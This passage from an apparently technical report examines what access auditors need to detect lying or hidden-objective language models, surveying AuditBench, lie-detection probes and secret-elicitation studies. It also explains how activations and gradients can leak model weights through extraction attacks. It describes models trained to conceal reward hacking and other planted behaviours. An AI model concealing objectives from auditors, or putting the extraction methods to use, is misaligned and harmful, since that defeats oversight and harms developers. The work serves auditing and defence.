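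The measured benefit of seeing the hidden layer is probably also too large, because the text-only auditor was so weak. Its probe received each question and reply as token counts compressed into 128 numbers, with no information about word order. The lies were false answers to easy questions, such as the claim that Bishkek is a type of cuisine. An auditor who looked up the facts would catch nearly all of them without access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources.

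Another problem is that the researchers computed the activations with the system prompt in place, so the probe may have partly detected the instruction to lie, which the text-only auditor never saw.

#### New types of lies

The results on other types of lies support this suspicion. With the most data and full access, probes scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on new types. In one new type, a user states a harmful purpose and the model deliberately picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about weapons. On Llama, probes given log-probabilities scored 0.57 on this type, and adding every hidden layer lowered the score to 0.49.

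Deeper access did help with some new lies. When Qwen falsely denied knowing an answer, full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87. An auditor couldn't expose this lie by looking up facts, because it is about what the model knows. More data helped less reliably, and going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new lies for probes that used hidden layers. Auditors rarely have labelled examples of the exact lie they are worried about, so 0.67 is a more realistic score to expect than 0.99.

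Activations seem most useful when a model lies confidently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compared two detectors on Gemma 2 9B while it concealed answers it knew. One used only the probabilities of the model's outputs, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model became more confident in its false answers. The other used activations, and its score stayed near 0.95. This result covers one model, and the output-based detector didn't check facts or ask follow-up questions. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

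### The hidden-objective auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective without being told what it was. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only send prompts and receive replies through an API did not.

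This is weaker evidence for access to internals than it first appears, because a team with both the weights and the training data could have found the objective by searching the data alone. Separating the effects of the two kinds of access would require giving some teams only the weights and others only the data. Only one team was limited to the API, so its failure may also partly reflect less skill or bad luck.

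API access can be enough to find some planted behaviours. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI agent that tests a model by holding hundreds of conversations with it in parallel. The agent found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

### AuditBench

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because the players can't take part again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI investigator, which let them compare 13 sets of tools. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was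 right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of replies, generating the user's turn or continuing raw text, with the investigator's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Writing the start of replies, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Generating the user's turn, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
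| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and they worked well only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered the rate by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Real misaligned models may not resemble either kind.

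Honesty steering did badly because the steered models often confessed to problems they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Other tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. In a model that cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, but missed the cheating.

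Access to model internals helped a lot in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. Ordinary chat exposed this in only one of 16 runs, compared with eight for sparse autoencoder features and 14 for activation oracles. But writing the start of the model's replies, with prompts from a second model, exposed it in 15. For another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, while having the model generate the user's turn exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

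The comparison isn't entirely fair to white-box methods. Most white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the second model could tailor its prompts to the investigator's suspicions. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model, and a stronger one might interpret the activations better. The scoring didn't penalise wrong guesses, so the success rates don't show how often each tool would lead an auditor to wrongly flag a harmless model.

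The most useful result for an auditor negotiating access is that the best tools needed more than a chat window but no access to the model's internals. A developer could let auditors write the start of the model's reply, or have the model continue raw text, without exposing any activations.

#### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where they trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. When the auditor started the model's reply with words like "My secret is:", the auditor guessed the secret over 90% of the time in two of the three settings. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it. One white-box method sometimes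 produced words associated with both genders, which could mislead the auditor.

In an earlier draft of this study, white-box tools did unrealistically well. The researchers had trained two of the three kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret, which left an unusually strong trace in the activations. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Narrow training data can easily lead experiments with planted behaviours to exaggerate the value of activations.

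### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real users' prompts, rather than planting behaviours to find. They then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

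They then tested whether interpretability tools help an AI auditor predict the effects of such edits. The auditor read a transcript and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour. Some auditors could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools made the estimates more accurate than reading the transcript alone. This held for both models studied and for auditors from three companies.

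The tools influenced the auditors' answers, but the cases where they misled offset the cases where they helped. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, natural language autoencoders explicitly described a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

An auditor with ordinary query access can make an edit and see what it does, rather than having to predict the effect. A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2. However, Karvonen and colleagues tested only whether the tools help explain behaviour that someone has already noticed. Activations might still help auditors find a problem that no one thought to look for, or show that a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

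Other studies suggest that internals add the most when the outputs contain little evidence. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditors on medical models with planted racial, gender and age biases. Black-box auditors did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that describe images. White-box detectors clearly outperformed detectors based on output probabilities when the errors came from language patterns the model had learned, but had no general advantage when the errors depended on the image. Even for the language-driven errors, a word's position in the reply was sometimes a better predictor than the output probabilities. Auditors should therefore compare a white-box detector with simple alternatives before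 concluding that detection requires the model's internals.

### Whether anyone has measured what gradients add

The comparisons above provide little evidence about gradients. The scale that Goyal and colleagues used stops at activations, and AuditBench and the study of unplanted behaviours didn't include gradient methods. The sandbagging game added fine-tuning only after the auditors had examined the same models without it. No study appears to have had comparable auditors examine the same models with and without gradients while keeping everything else the same.

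The closest study is *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), which built internal directions for concepts such as gender from activations, activation gradients or weight gradients, and compared the results on 15 tasks and ten language models. For a sentence that could continue with "she" or "he", the activation method fills in each word in turn and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The gradient method stops before the word, calculates the gradient of the loss for each of the two words, and subtracts one gradient from the other. Both methods average the differences over many sentences.

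Directions built from activations were best at detecting a concept, while those built from gradients were best at changing the model's behaviour, as expected, since a gradient describes how to change an output. Activation gradients provided most of the benefit, so an auditor who wants better steering may not need weight gradients.

The comparison puts the activation method at a disadvantage in the steering tests, because the method learns from the model's state after the model has read the word, but steering has to act before the model chooses the word. The study measured how well the methods work but didn't test whether auditors reach better conclusions with them.

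*Grad Detect* (2026) builds a hallucination detector from gradients at each layer, arguing that they can expose internal conflict that may not show in the model's output probabilities. To justify a request for gradients, a detector like this would have to beat an activation probe trained on the same examples.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the AuditBench models are public. Researchers could give two groups of AI investigators read and write access to activations, and give one group gradients as well. Both groups should get the same computing budget, because saving computation is one of the main advantages of gradients. Some of the models should have no hidden behaviour, so that the researchers can measure false alarms.

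### Deciding whether to ask for more access

An auditor preparing a request can use the same kind of comparison on a smaller scale:

1. **Write down the claim and what would disprove it.** If the claim is about outputs, such as a refusal rate or a fairness gap, the auditor probably needs more queries. If it is about something the outputs may not reveal, such as whether the developer swapped responses, deeper access may be essential.

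2. **Check whether more queries still help.** The auditor can repeat a test with 100, 300 and 1,000 queries and compare the results. In the lie-detection task, auditors without hidden layers were still improving at 3,000 transcripts. In the swapped-response task, auditors who saw only predictions stayed at 0.50, so extra queries would have been wasted.

3. **Start with permissions that expose little.** These include log-probabilities, writing the start of a reply and continuing raw text. AuditBench suggests that the auditor should also budget for a second model to write varied prompts.

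4. **Rehearse on an open model.** The auditor plants the suspected problem in some copies and leaves others clean, then compares audits with and without the extra access, allowing the same time and computing power for each. It is worth planting the problem in more than one way, since AuditBench's results depended so heavily on training. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) suggests another useful control, which is to give some auditors internal evidence from the wrong case. If they do just as well with it, the evidence isn't contributing anything.

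5. **Test on a different version of the problem.** A probe that catches one type of lie should also face another type that the auditor didn't use to train it.

6. **Work out what the access is worth in time or queries.** Suppose auditors with outputs alone find 60% of the planted problems in 40 hours and 75% in 80 hours, while auditors with activations find 75% in 40 hours. The activations are then worth about 40 hours of work. If the developer would need weeks to build the interface, the auditor should probably ask for the extra hours instead.

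Small rehearsals can't measure such differences reliably. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 75% one at the usual 5% significance level, a rehearsal needs about 150 independent trials in each group. Few organisations could afford that with human auditors, but AI investigators make it practical. AuditBench ran each set of tools almost 900 times, although those runs covered only 14 behaviours. A small rehearsal can still reveal very large effects, such as a tool that finds nothing or one that flags every clean model.

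A request for gradients needs a more specific comparison, which depends on what the auditor wants them for. If the auditor wants to trace causes, the rehearsal should compare gradients with activation patching, using the same amount of compute for each. If the auditor wants to find prompts that make the model fail, it should compare gradients with a strong language model that searches using only the audited model's outputs. If the auditor wants to restore hidden abilities, it should compare a custom loss with an ordinary fine-tuning service.

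## Working out what activations and gradients give away

A developer may refuse to provide gradients, even if they would clearly improve an audit, because it fears that the auditor could rebuild the model from the numbers the server returns. Simple algebra shows when that fear is justified.

### What one layer reveals

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers. Each layer multiplies an activation vector *x* by a weight matrix *W* to produce an output *y* = *Wx*. Suppose the rows of *W* are (2, −1) and (3, 4), and *x* is (5, 1). The entries of *y* are then 2 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 9 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 19.

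The gradient of the first output with respect to *x* is (2, −1), the first row of *W*. An auditor who can choose any of the layer's outputs as the target can therefore copy the matrix, one row per backward pass. The gradient of the same output with respect to the weights is (5, 1) for the first row and zero for the second, so it reveals the activations instead.

Auditors more often choose a logit, which comes many layers later. If δ is the logit's gradient with respect to *y*, the chain rule gives:

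gradient with respect to *x* = *W*ᵀδ

gradient with respect to *W* = δ*x*ᵀ

For δ = (0.2, 0.1), the gradient with respect to *x* is (0.7, 0.2), a weighted sum of the two rows. To separate the rows, an auditor needs to see δ as well as the gradient, for two backward passes whose values of δ aren't multiples of each other.

Activations on both sides of a layer are just as revealing. The auditor knows that (5, 1) goes in and (9, 19) comes out. If (1, 2) then produces (0, 11), the first row of *W*, (*a*, *b*), must satisfy 5*a* + *b* = 9 and *a* + 2*b* = 0, so it is (2, −1). Recovering the weights of a layer with 16,384 inputs takes at least 16,384 such pairs. Every token in a prompt supplies one pair, so 17 prompts of 1,000 tokens could be enough if the server returned exact values. Write access is more direct, since writing (1, 0) into the layer returns the first column of *W*, (2, 3).

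These equations work only if the auditor sees both sides of the same linear step. Activations read ten layers apart are separated by many nonlinear steps, so the auditor has no linear system to solve. Limiting where an auditor can read therefore protects the weights much better than limiting the number of prompts.

Li, Wang and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026). They studied a form of encrypted computing in which the user's computer handles the nonlinear steps and so receives the activations around every linear layer. The service shuffles the numbers in each vector to protect the weights. By sending the same prompt repeatedly, the researchers got vectors that, apart from the shuffling, differed only by tiny rounding errors. This let them match up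 the shuffled numbers and solve for the weights, at an estimated cost of under a dollar per model. The copies predicted text worse than the originals, but at most six minutes of fine-tuning nearly closed the gap.

The recovered weights become less accurate as models grow, and a trillion-weight model is about 14,000 times the size of Pythia-70m. But an audit interface would normally return unshuffled activations for varied prompts, which would make the equations easier to solve.

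### From small networks to production models

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proved that input gradients are enough to recover a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. In the toy network from the start of this report, the gradient is 0 for negative inputs and 1.5 for positive ones, and this jump of 1.5 is the product of the two weights. With many hidden units, the attacker searches along a line for each point where a unit switches on or off, then subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. The number of gradient queries grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units. Without gradients, the attacker needs about *d* times as many queries, where *d* is the number of inputs to the network.

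They also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on outputs alone needed 1,000 queries. The advantage shrank to about tenfold for two larger networks.

None of this carried over directly to language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles: language models take tokens as input, use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, contain attention and normalisation, are far larger, and return values with limited precision. An interface that accepts embeddings would remove only the first obstacle.

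Carlini and colleagues attacked the last layer instead. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final activation by a matrix *W*, and the activation has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. If the vocabulary had three tokens and the activation had two numbers, every set of logits would lie on the same plane. The attacker collects logits for many prompts and counts how many independent directions they span, which gives the model's width (the length of its activation vectors). The attacker can also recover *W* from the same logits, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

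At the time, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers pushed four new tokens at a time into the top five until they had a complete set of logits. The costs were low:

| Model | Queries for the last matrix | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ada | Under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | Under 40 million | $12 |
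| Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under 400 million each (estimated) | $2,000 and $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI approved the experiments, and the researchers did not extract the GPT-3.5 matrices. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. Major models no longer accept the queries that the attack used, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026).

An auditor who receives the full logits would not need those queries, and one who also reads the final activations could remove the unknown mixing. But the last matrix is a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 16,384, it has 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of a trillion-weight model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. Two years later, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) still calls the layer underneath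 the "genuinely hard question".

#### Feedforward blocks

More recent attacks recover blocks deep inside a model, but they assume much more access, with the attacker choosing the numbers that enter a feedforward block and reading the numbers that come out. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked small image models by nudging the input in pairs of directions and measuring how the output curved. Each hidden unit bends the output along the direction of its own weights, so the same directions appear in every measurement, and an optimiser can pick them out. With 8,193 queries, they closely recovered about nine in ten of these directions. After 12,000 more queries to fit the remaining weights, they put the copied block into the original model, which gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images.

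In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) recovered the more complicated blocks found in modern language models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. When the target ran at the precision real systems usually use, the typical error in the copy's output was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no copy matched every stored weight.

Neither attack uses gradients, but gradients would reduce the computation such attacks need. Hasan and Vassilev's procedure takes 2*d*² + 1 queries for a block with *d* inputs, or about 537 million at a width of 16,384. Subtracting gradients at nearby points gives the same curvature in 2*d* backward passes for each combination of outputs. With the 16 combinations used in their experiment, this would take about 524,000 backward passes at that width, assuming the method still worked.

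These attacks fall far short of copying a whole frontier model. Shi and Fu attacked blocks in isolation, and note that working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved". But an auditor who can write any activation just before a block and read the result just after it has almost the access these attacks assume. A developer can avoid giving that access and still allow activation patching by having the auditor name the two runs and the place to patch, and having the server copy the values across.

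### How much data leaves the server

A developer may also cap the total amount of data an auditor can take away. This guards against unknown attacks and someone hiding stolen weights among permitted results. A trillion weights at one byte each occupy 1 terabyte, so a much lower cap would seem to rule out a complete copy.

However, activations take up a lot of space. A vector of 16,384 two-byte numbers is about 33 kilobytes, so the activations for about 30 million tokens at a single layer take up as much space as the weights. At this width, activations for the 16 billion tokens used to train the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would fill 524 terabytes per layer. The full weight gradient from a single backward pass would reach the cap.

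The cap would have to be well below a terabyte, because thieves can compress weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that they could shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, and compressing it 16 times leaves 125 gigabytes. To train a probe, an auditor might export one layer's activations for 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, which would take up 98 gigabytes. From volume alone, the developer could hardly tell this routine export from the theft of the whole model.

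Computing on the server largely removes the conflict. If the server averages the activations over each transcript, the 98 gigabytes shrink to 98 megabytes. If it runs the finished probe and returns one two-byte score per transcript, it sends only 6 kilobytes. Similarly, an input gradient for a 1,000-token prompt takes up 33 megabytes, but one attribution score per token takes up 2 kilobytes.

Summaries can still leak the activation if the auditor controls how the server computes them. An auditor who can choose a probe's direction can set it to (1, 0, 0, …) to get the activation's first number, then to (0, 1, 0, …) to get the second. After 16,384 probes, the auditor has the whole vector. The server therefore has to count the numbers it returns over the whole audit, as well as limit each reply.

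### What else an audit can expose

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers a wider range of risks. It is the report of a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google and contributions from 39 experts. The report rates each type of access against seven categories of security risk, and against the risk that someone uses the model to cause real-world harm. For model theft, it rates reading a model's internals as high risk, and both writing to them and ordinary queries as medium. The taskforce considers write access the most dangerous overall, mainly because someone could use it to plant backdoors or remove safety controls.

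These ratings, which the report calls indicative, are too broad to decide whether to grant a request for gradients. The report gives a single rating to reading activations and reading weights, and it doesn't rate gradients separately. Its medium rating for theft through write access also looks too low given the attacks on feedforward blocks that appeared three months later.

#### Distillation

A competitor can imitate a model by training another model on its replies, without learning its weights. Hurel and colleagues count this as model theft and cite OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done it. Any customer can try this, so an auditor's ordinary queries add little to the risk. The model's raw reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards would be more useful to an imitator, because customers can't normally get them.

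#### Training data

Weight gradients can reveal the text that produced them, since δ*x*ᵀ contains the activations. The gradients for the embedding table can show which tokens were present, because a token that never appeared has a gradient of zero (unless the model also uses the table to compute its logits). *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes attacks of this kind on federated learning, in which participants keep their data private but share gradients. In *SOMP* (2026), Li and Li recovered meaningful text even from gradients that combined 128 samples.

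If the auditor supplied the text, the gradients reveal nothing new about it. But influence functions require the server to compute gradients on the developer's training data, which could reveal that data, so the server should return only the influence scores.

#### Trade secrets

An auditor can learn a model's width from its activations and its depth from the number of layers on offer. Developers treat such details as secret. OpenAI, for example, asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hurel and colleagues think training data poses a greater risk than a model's internals of helping a rival build a similar model. Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one developer to the next. An auditing firm could reduce this risk by assigning different staff to competing developers.

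#### Misuse of the findings

A successful audit may produce prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or a steering direction that stops the model from refusing requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that such findings could help attackers if they leaked, and that a malicious auditor could prepare a cyberattack with a model that no longer refuses. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how auditors will disclose vulnerabilities, including a deadline, set in hours, for reporting dangerous capabilities to the developer.

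Model weights can leak without a sophisticated attack. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. An audit interface that keeps the weights on the developer's server could not leak them in this way.

#### The auditor's own secrets

An auditor who runs prompts on the developer's server also reveals the test questions to the developer, who could then train the model to pass them. Leaving prompts out of the logs reduces this risk, but the auditor has to trust the developer to do it. Secure enclaves could offer stronger protection.

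### What the defences cost the audit

Rate limits do little against an auditor who can read a layer's inputs and outputs, but they work better against attacks that take millions of queries. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker on a public interface can spread queries over many accounts. This should be less of a problem in an audit with a few named users.

Making the returned values less exact also protects the model less than it appears to. When Hasan and Vassilev's target model rounded its outputs to four decimal places, the average match between recovered and true directions fell from about 0.92 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect. They then used larger nudges, which made the rounding error relatively small, and the match returned to 0.92. Adding random noise failed in much the same way. Milli and colleagues found that averaging gradients over nearby inputs, a common way to make them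 easier to read, barely protected the model.

Adding enough noise would stop an attack, but it would also make the auditor's results less accurate, by an amount that depends on the method. A probe that averages over 1,000 tokens reduces independent noise by a factor of about 32, so its accuracy may barely drop. An attacker can also average out the noise by repeating a prompt, unless the server adds the same noise every time.

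Offering a fixed set of operations gives the developer more control. The set might include running a probe, scoring the tokens in a prompt and patching between two named runs, without returning both sides of a linear layer. Hurel and colleagues similarly recommend limiting the interface to the agreed evaluation task. The set has to be broad, though, because auditors often discover what they need halfway through an audit. For steering, it should let them choose their own control directions, which were very important in the Mythos 5 experiments.

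Logging can reveal an attack in progress. Thousands of nearly identical activations written to the same place would look suspicious, but an auditor who estimates a gradient by finite differences leaves the same pattern, so a person should ask for an explanation before the system cuts off access. To guard against theft, Hurel and colleagues also recommend screening staff and agreeing on how auditors store transcripts. They would ban "distillation-style" data collection during the evaluation. Unless the contract defines that term narrowly, the ban could prevent honest auditors from keeping the transcripts they need to support their findings.

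| Defence | What it breaks or weakens |
|---|---|
| Limits on queries | Sampling for rare failures, patching components one at a time, automated investigators that hold hundreds of conversations |
| Limits on exported data | Training sparse autoencoders or transcoders on the auditor's own computers, exporting weight gradients |
| Rounded or noisy values | Finite differences, second derivatives, estimates of small effects |
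| No reading on both sides of a layer | Training transcoders, AtP*, detailed circuit tracing |
| Patching only between named runs | Searches over activations, steering with the auditor's own directions |
| Fixed menu of operations | RelP and other modified backward passes, custom losses, methods invented during the audit |
| Logging of prompts | Tests that the developer must not see |
| Vetting | No method, but it can exclude small or independent groups |

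Vetting also gives the developer a say in who does the audit. A developer could reject a critical auditor on security grounds that nobody outside the company can check. Published criteria, or an outside body that applies them, would make this harder.

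## Providing gradients through a remote interface

Most of these defences assume that the weights stay on the developer's server and that the auditor sends requests to it. Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access in a 2022 paper. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) quotes his definition, "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The developer sets up this interaction by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls should stop people from using the system to cause harm, and from modifying or copying it to escape the restrictions.

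The definition doesn't specify which operations an outsider should get. Bucknall and Trager tried to answer that question by studying what access safety researchers use and lack.

### What researchers needed in 2023

The study drew on 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. The papers were relevant work that five AI organisations had published since 2020, and papers that cited that work. For each paper, the study recorded how the researchers had accessed the model and what they had done with it.

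None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on a commercial interface alone. Fourteen studied models that the researchers or their employer had built, nine studied open models, and two combined several kinds of access. Five of the 15 papers on evaluating models used only a commercial interface. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead.

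Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" with these functions:

- information about the model, such as its size, fine-tuning and training data
- logits, and control over how the server picks tokens from them
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out
- fine-tuning, at least on the researcher's own examples
- families of models that differ in one respect, such as size

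Bucknall and Trager left all access to internals, including activations and gradients, off the list because it was sensitive and the methods that used it were immature. They did judge gradients essential for some work on robustness (how well models withstand unusual or hostile inputs), though their sample had only seven papers on robustness.

The argument that interpretability techniques are too immature is weaker now, though the concern about sensitivity remains. One interviewee said that no technique could yet run on the largest models, but Anthropic has since used several on its own production models. The paper counts reflect what researchers did with the access they had, so they probably understate the demand for gradients from closed models.

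Bucknall and Trager separate computing with a model's internals from seeing them, a distinction that matters a lot for audits. A researcher can train a probe on activations without viewing them, or switch off part of a model without knowing what values it held. An interface can therefore support many experiments while returning very little data.

### NNsight and NDIF: sending the experiment to the model

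Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a research service that works this way. The NNsight software runs on the researcher's computer, and a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), runs the models.

The researcher's computer first downloads a copy of the model that has the names and sizes of all its parts but no weights. As the researcher writes code against this copy, NNsight records each operation in the intervention graph without running it. NNsight can check that the sizes fit together before it sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF inserts the graph into a model that is already in memory. Once no later step needs a value, NDIF discards it unless the researcher has marked it with a save command.

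A researcher requests a gradient in much the same way, by naming an activation and specifying the quantity to differentiate. The graph can also change a gradient as it passes back through the model, for instance by setting it to zero at one layer. Methods that modify the backward pass, such as RelP, need this control.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how long activation patching took on a machine of their own and through NDIF:

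| Model | Patching on own machine | Patching through NDIF | Loading on own machine | Set-up through NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.99 s | 2.37 s | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |

The remote service is faster overall because it has already loaded the model. An auditor of a closed model can't load it locally, so the relevant delay is the extra 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per request. That is negligible for one large job, but half a second for each of 100,000 separate patches would add about 14 hours, so the auditor should bundle them. An NNsight "session" sends many runs as a single request and lets later runs use the results of earlier ones.

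These timings cover only forward passes, so they don't include the time a backward pass would add. In tests with up to 100 simulated users on one GPU, the typical response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled requests one after another. This would hardly affect a human audit team, but it would noticeably slow an AI investigator that sends hundreds of requests at once.

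NDIF's largest published pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of closed models a key limitation and argue that companies could adopt the design while keeping their weights secret. That seems right, but companies would have to change parts of the design. The empty copy of the model, for instance, reveals its whole architecture. NDIF also has users work on a copy of the weights, which prevents one user from damaging the model for everyone else but doesn't keep the weights secret.

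### Tinker: training through a few calls

Tinker offers a narrower kind of access. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the customer writes the training loop on an ordinary computer, using a few main calls to the server:

- `forward_backward`, which runs the customer's examples through the model, computes the weight gradients and adds them to a running total
- `optim_step`, which uses that total to update the weights
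- `sample`, which generates text from the updated model

Tinker's documentation is inconsistent about whether the first call returns gradients. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* describes the result as containing "outputs, loss, and gradients". But *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* lists fields for each example's outputs, such as the log-probability of each token, and for some training statistics, but none for gradients. The gradients apparently stay on the server until the next update. Tinker's published calls don't return activations or input gradients either.

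Tinker also doesn't train the model's own weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. For a layer with 8,000 inputs, 8,000 outputs and a LoRA rank of 32, the thin matrices have 512,000 weights in total, compared with 64 million in *W*. Thinking Machines believes this works as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes. But influence functions on the original model need gradients with respect to *W*, so LoRA would not be enough for them.

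Customers can download the thin matrices, but comparing them before and after an update would mostly show whether each gradient was positive or negative, and little about its size. Tinker's usual optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the first step moves almost every trained weight by about the same amount.

An auditor could use Tinker's calls to bring out hidden abilities, or to train the modified model that importance sampling needs. The auditor would need an interface more like NNsight to trace causes inside the model.

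More than one company offers this interface. Fireworks AI documents the same method for custom losses, and Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server with the same two main calls, which can train either thin matrices or the full weights. Model size doesn't seem to be a barrier, as Tinker has let customers fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, since December 2025.

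#### Closed models

NDIF and Tinker mainly serve open-weight models, and neither offers the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In one brief exception, Thinking Machines put its own new model on Tinker in November 2026 while the weights were still closed, according to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Customers could fine-tune the model and sample from it, but could not download what they had trained. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete.

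Thinking Machines has run backward passes on a closed model for outside users. This is weak evidence about what other developers would accept, because Thinking Machines was about to release the weights and had little to lose from a leak. OpenAI, which intends to keep its weights private, is closing its fine-tuning platform.

### One attribution-patching job, from request to result

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model approves risky payments less often when told that someone will check. The auditor writes two 1,000-token prompts that differ in one word. One contains "A reviewer will read this log" and the other "A reviewer will skip this log". The auditor wants to know which attention heads carry this difference to the model's decision.

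The request specifies:

- the exact version of the model
- the two prompts, as token numbers
- the target, which is the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "reject" after the last token
- the places to examine, here the output of every attention head at every token
- the calculation, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two runs and adds up the products within each head
- the values to return, which are one score per head and token, and the target's value on each prompt

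Suppose a model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. The server runs the "read" prompt and stores the heads' outputs, about 655 million numbers. It does the same for the "skip" prompt, then runs a backward pass from the target to get a gradient for each of those numbers. At two bytes per number, the three sets take up 3.9 gigabytes. The server subtracts one set of outputs from the other, multiplies the differences by the gradients, and adds up the 128 products for each head at each token. This leaves 5.12 million scores, or about 10 megabytes. If the auditor only needs a total for each head, the server can add up the scores across tokens and return 5,120 totals in 10 kilobytes. Either way, it then deletes the rest of the data.

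Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include a short program for attribution patching through NDIF, but it sends the activations and gradients back to the user. That is fine for an open model, but with a closed one the program has to do the multiplication before the save command, so that only the result is returned.

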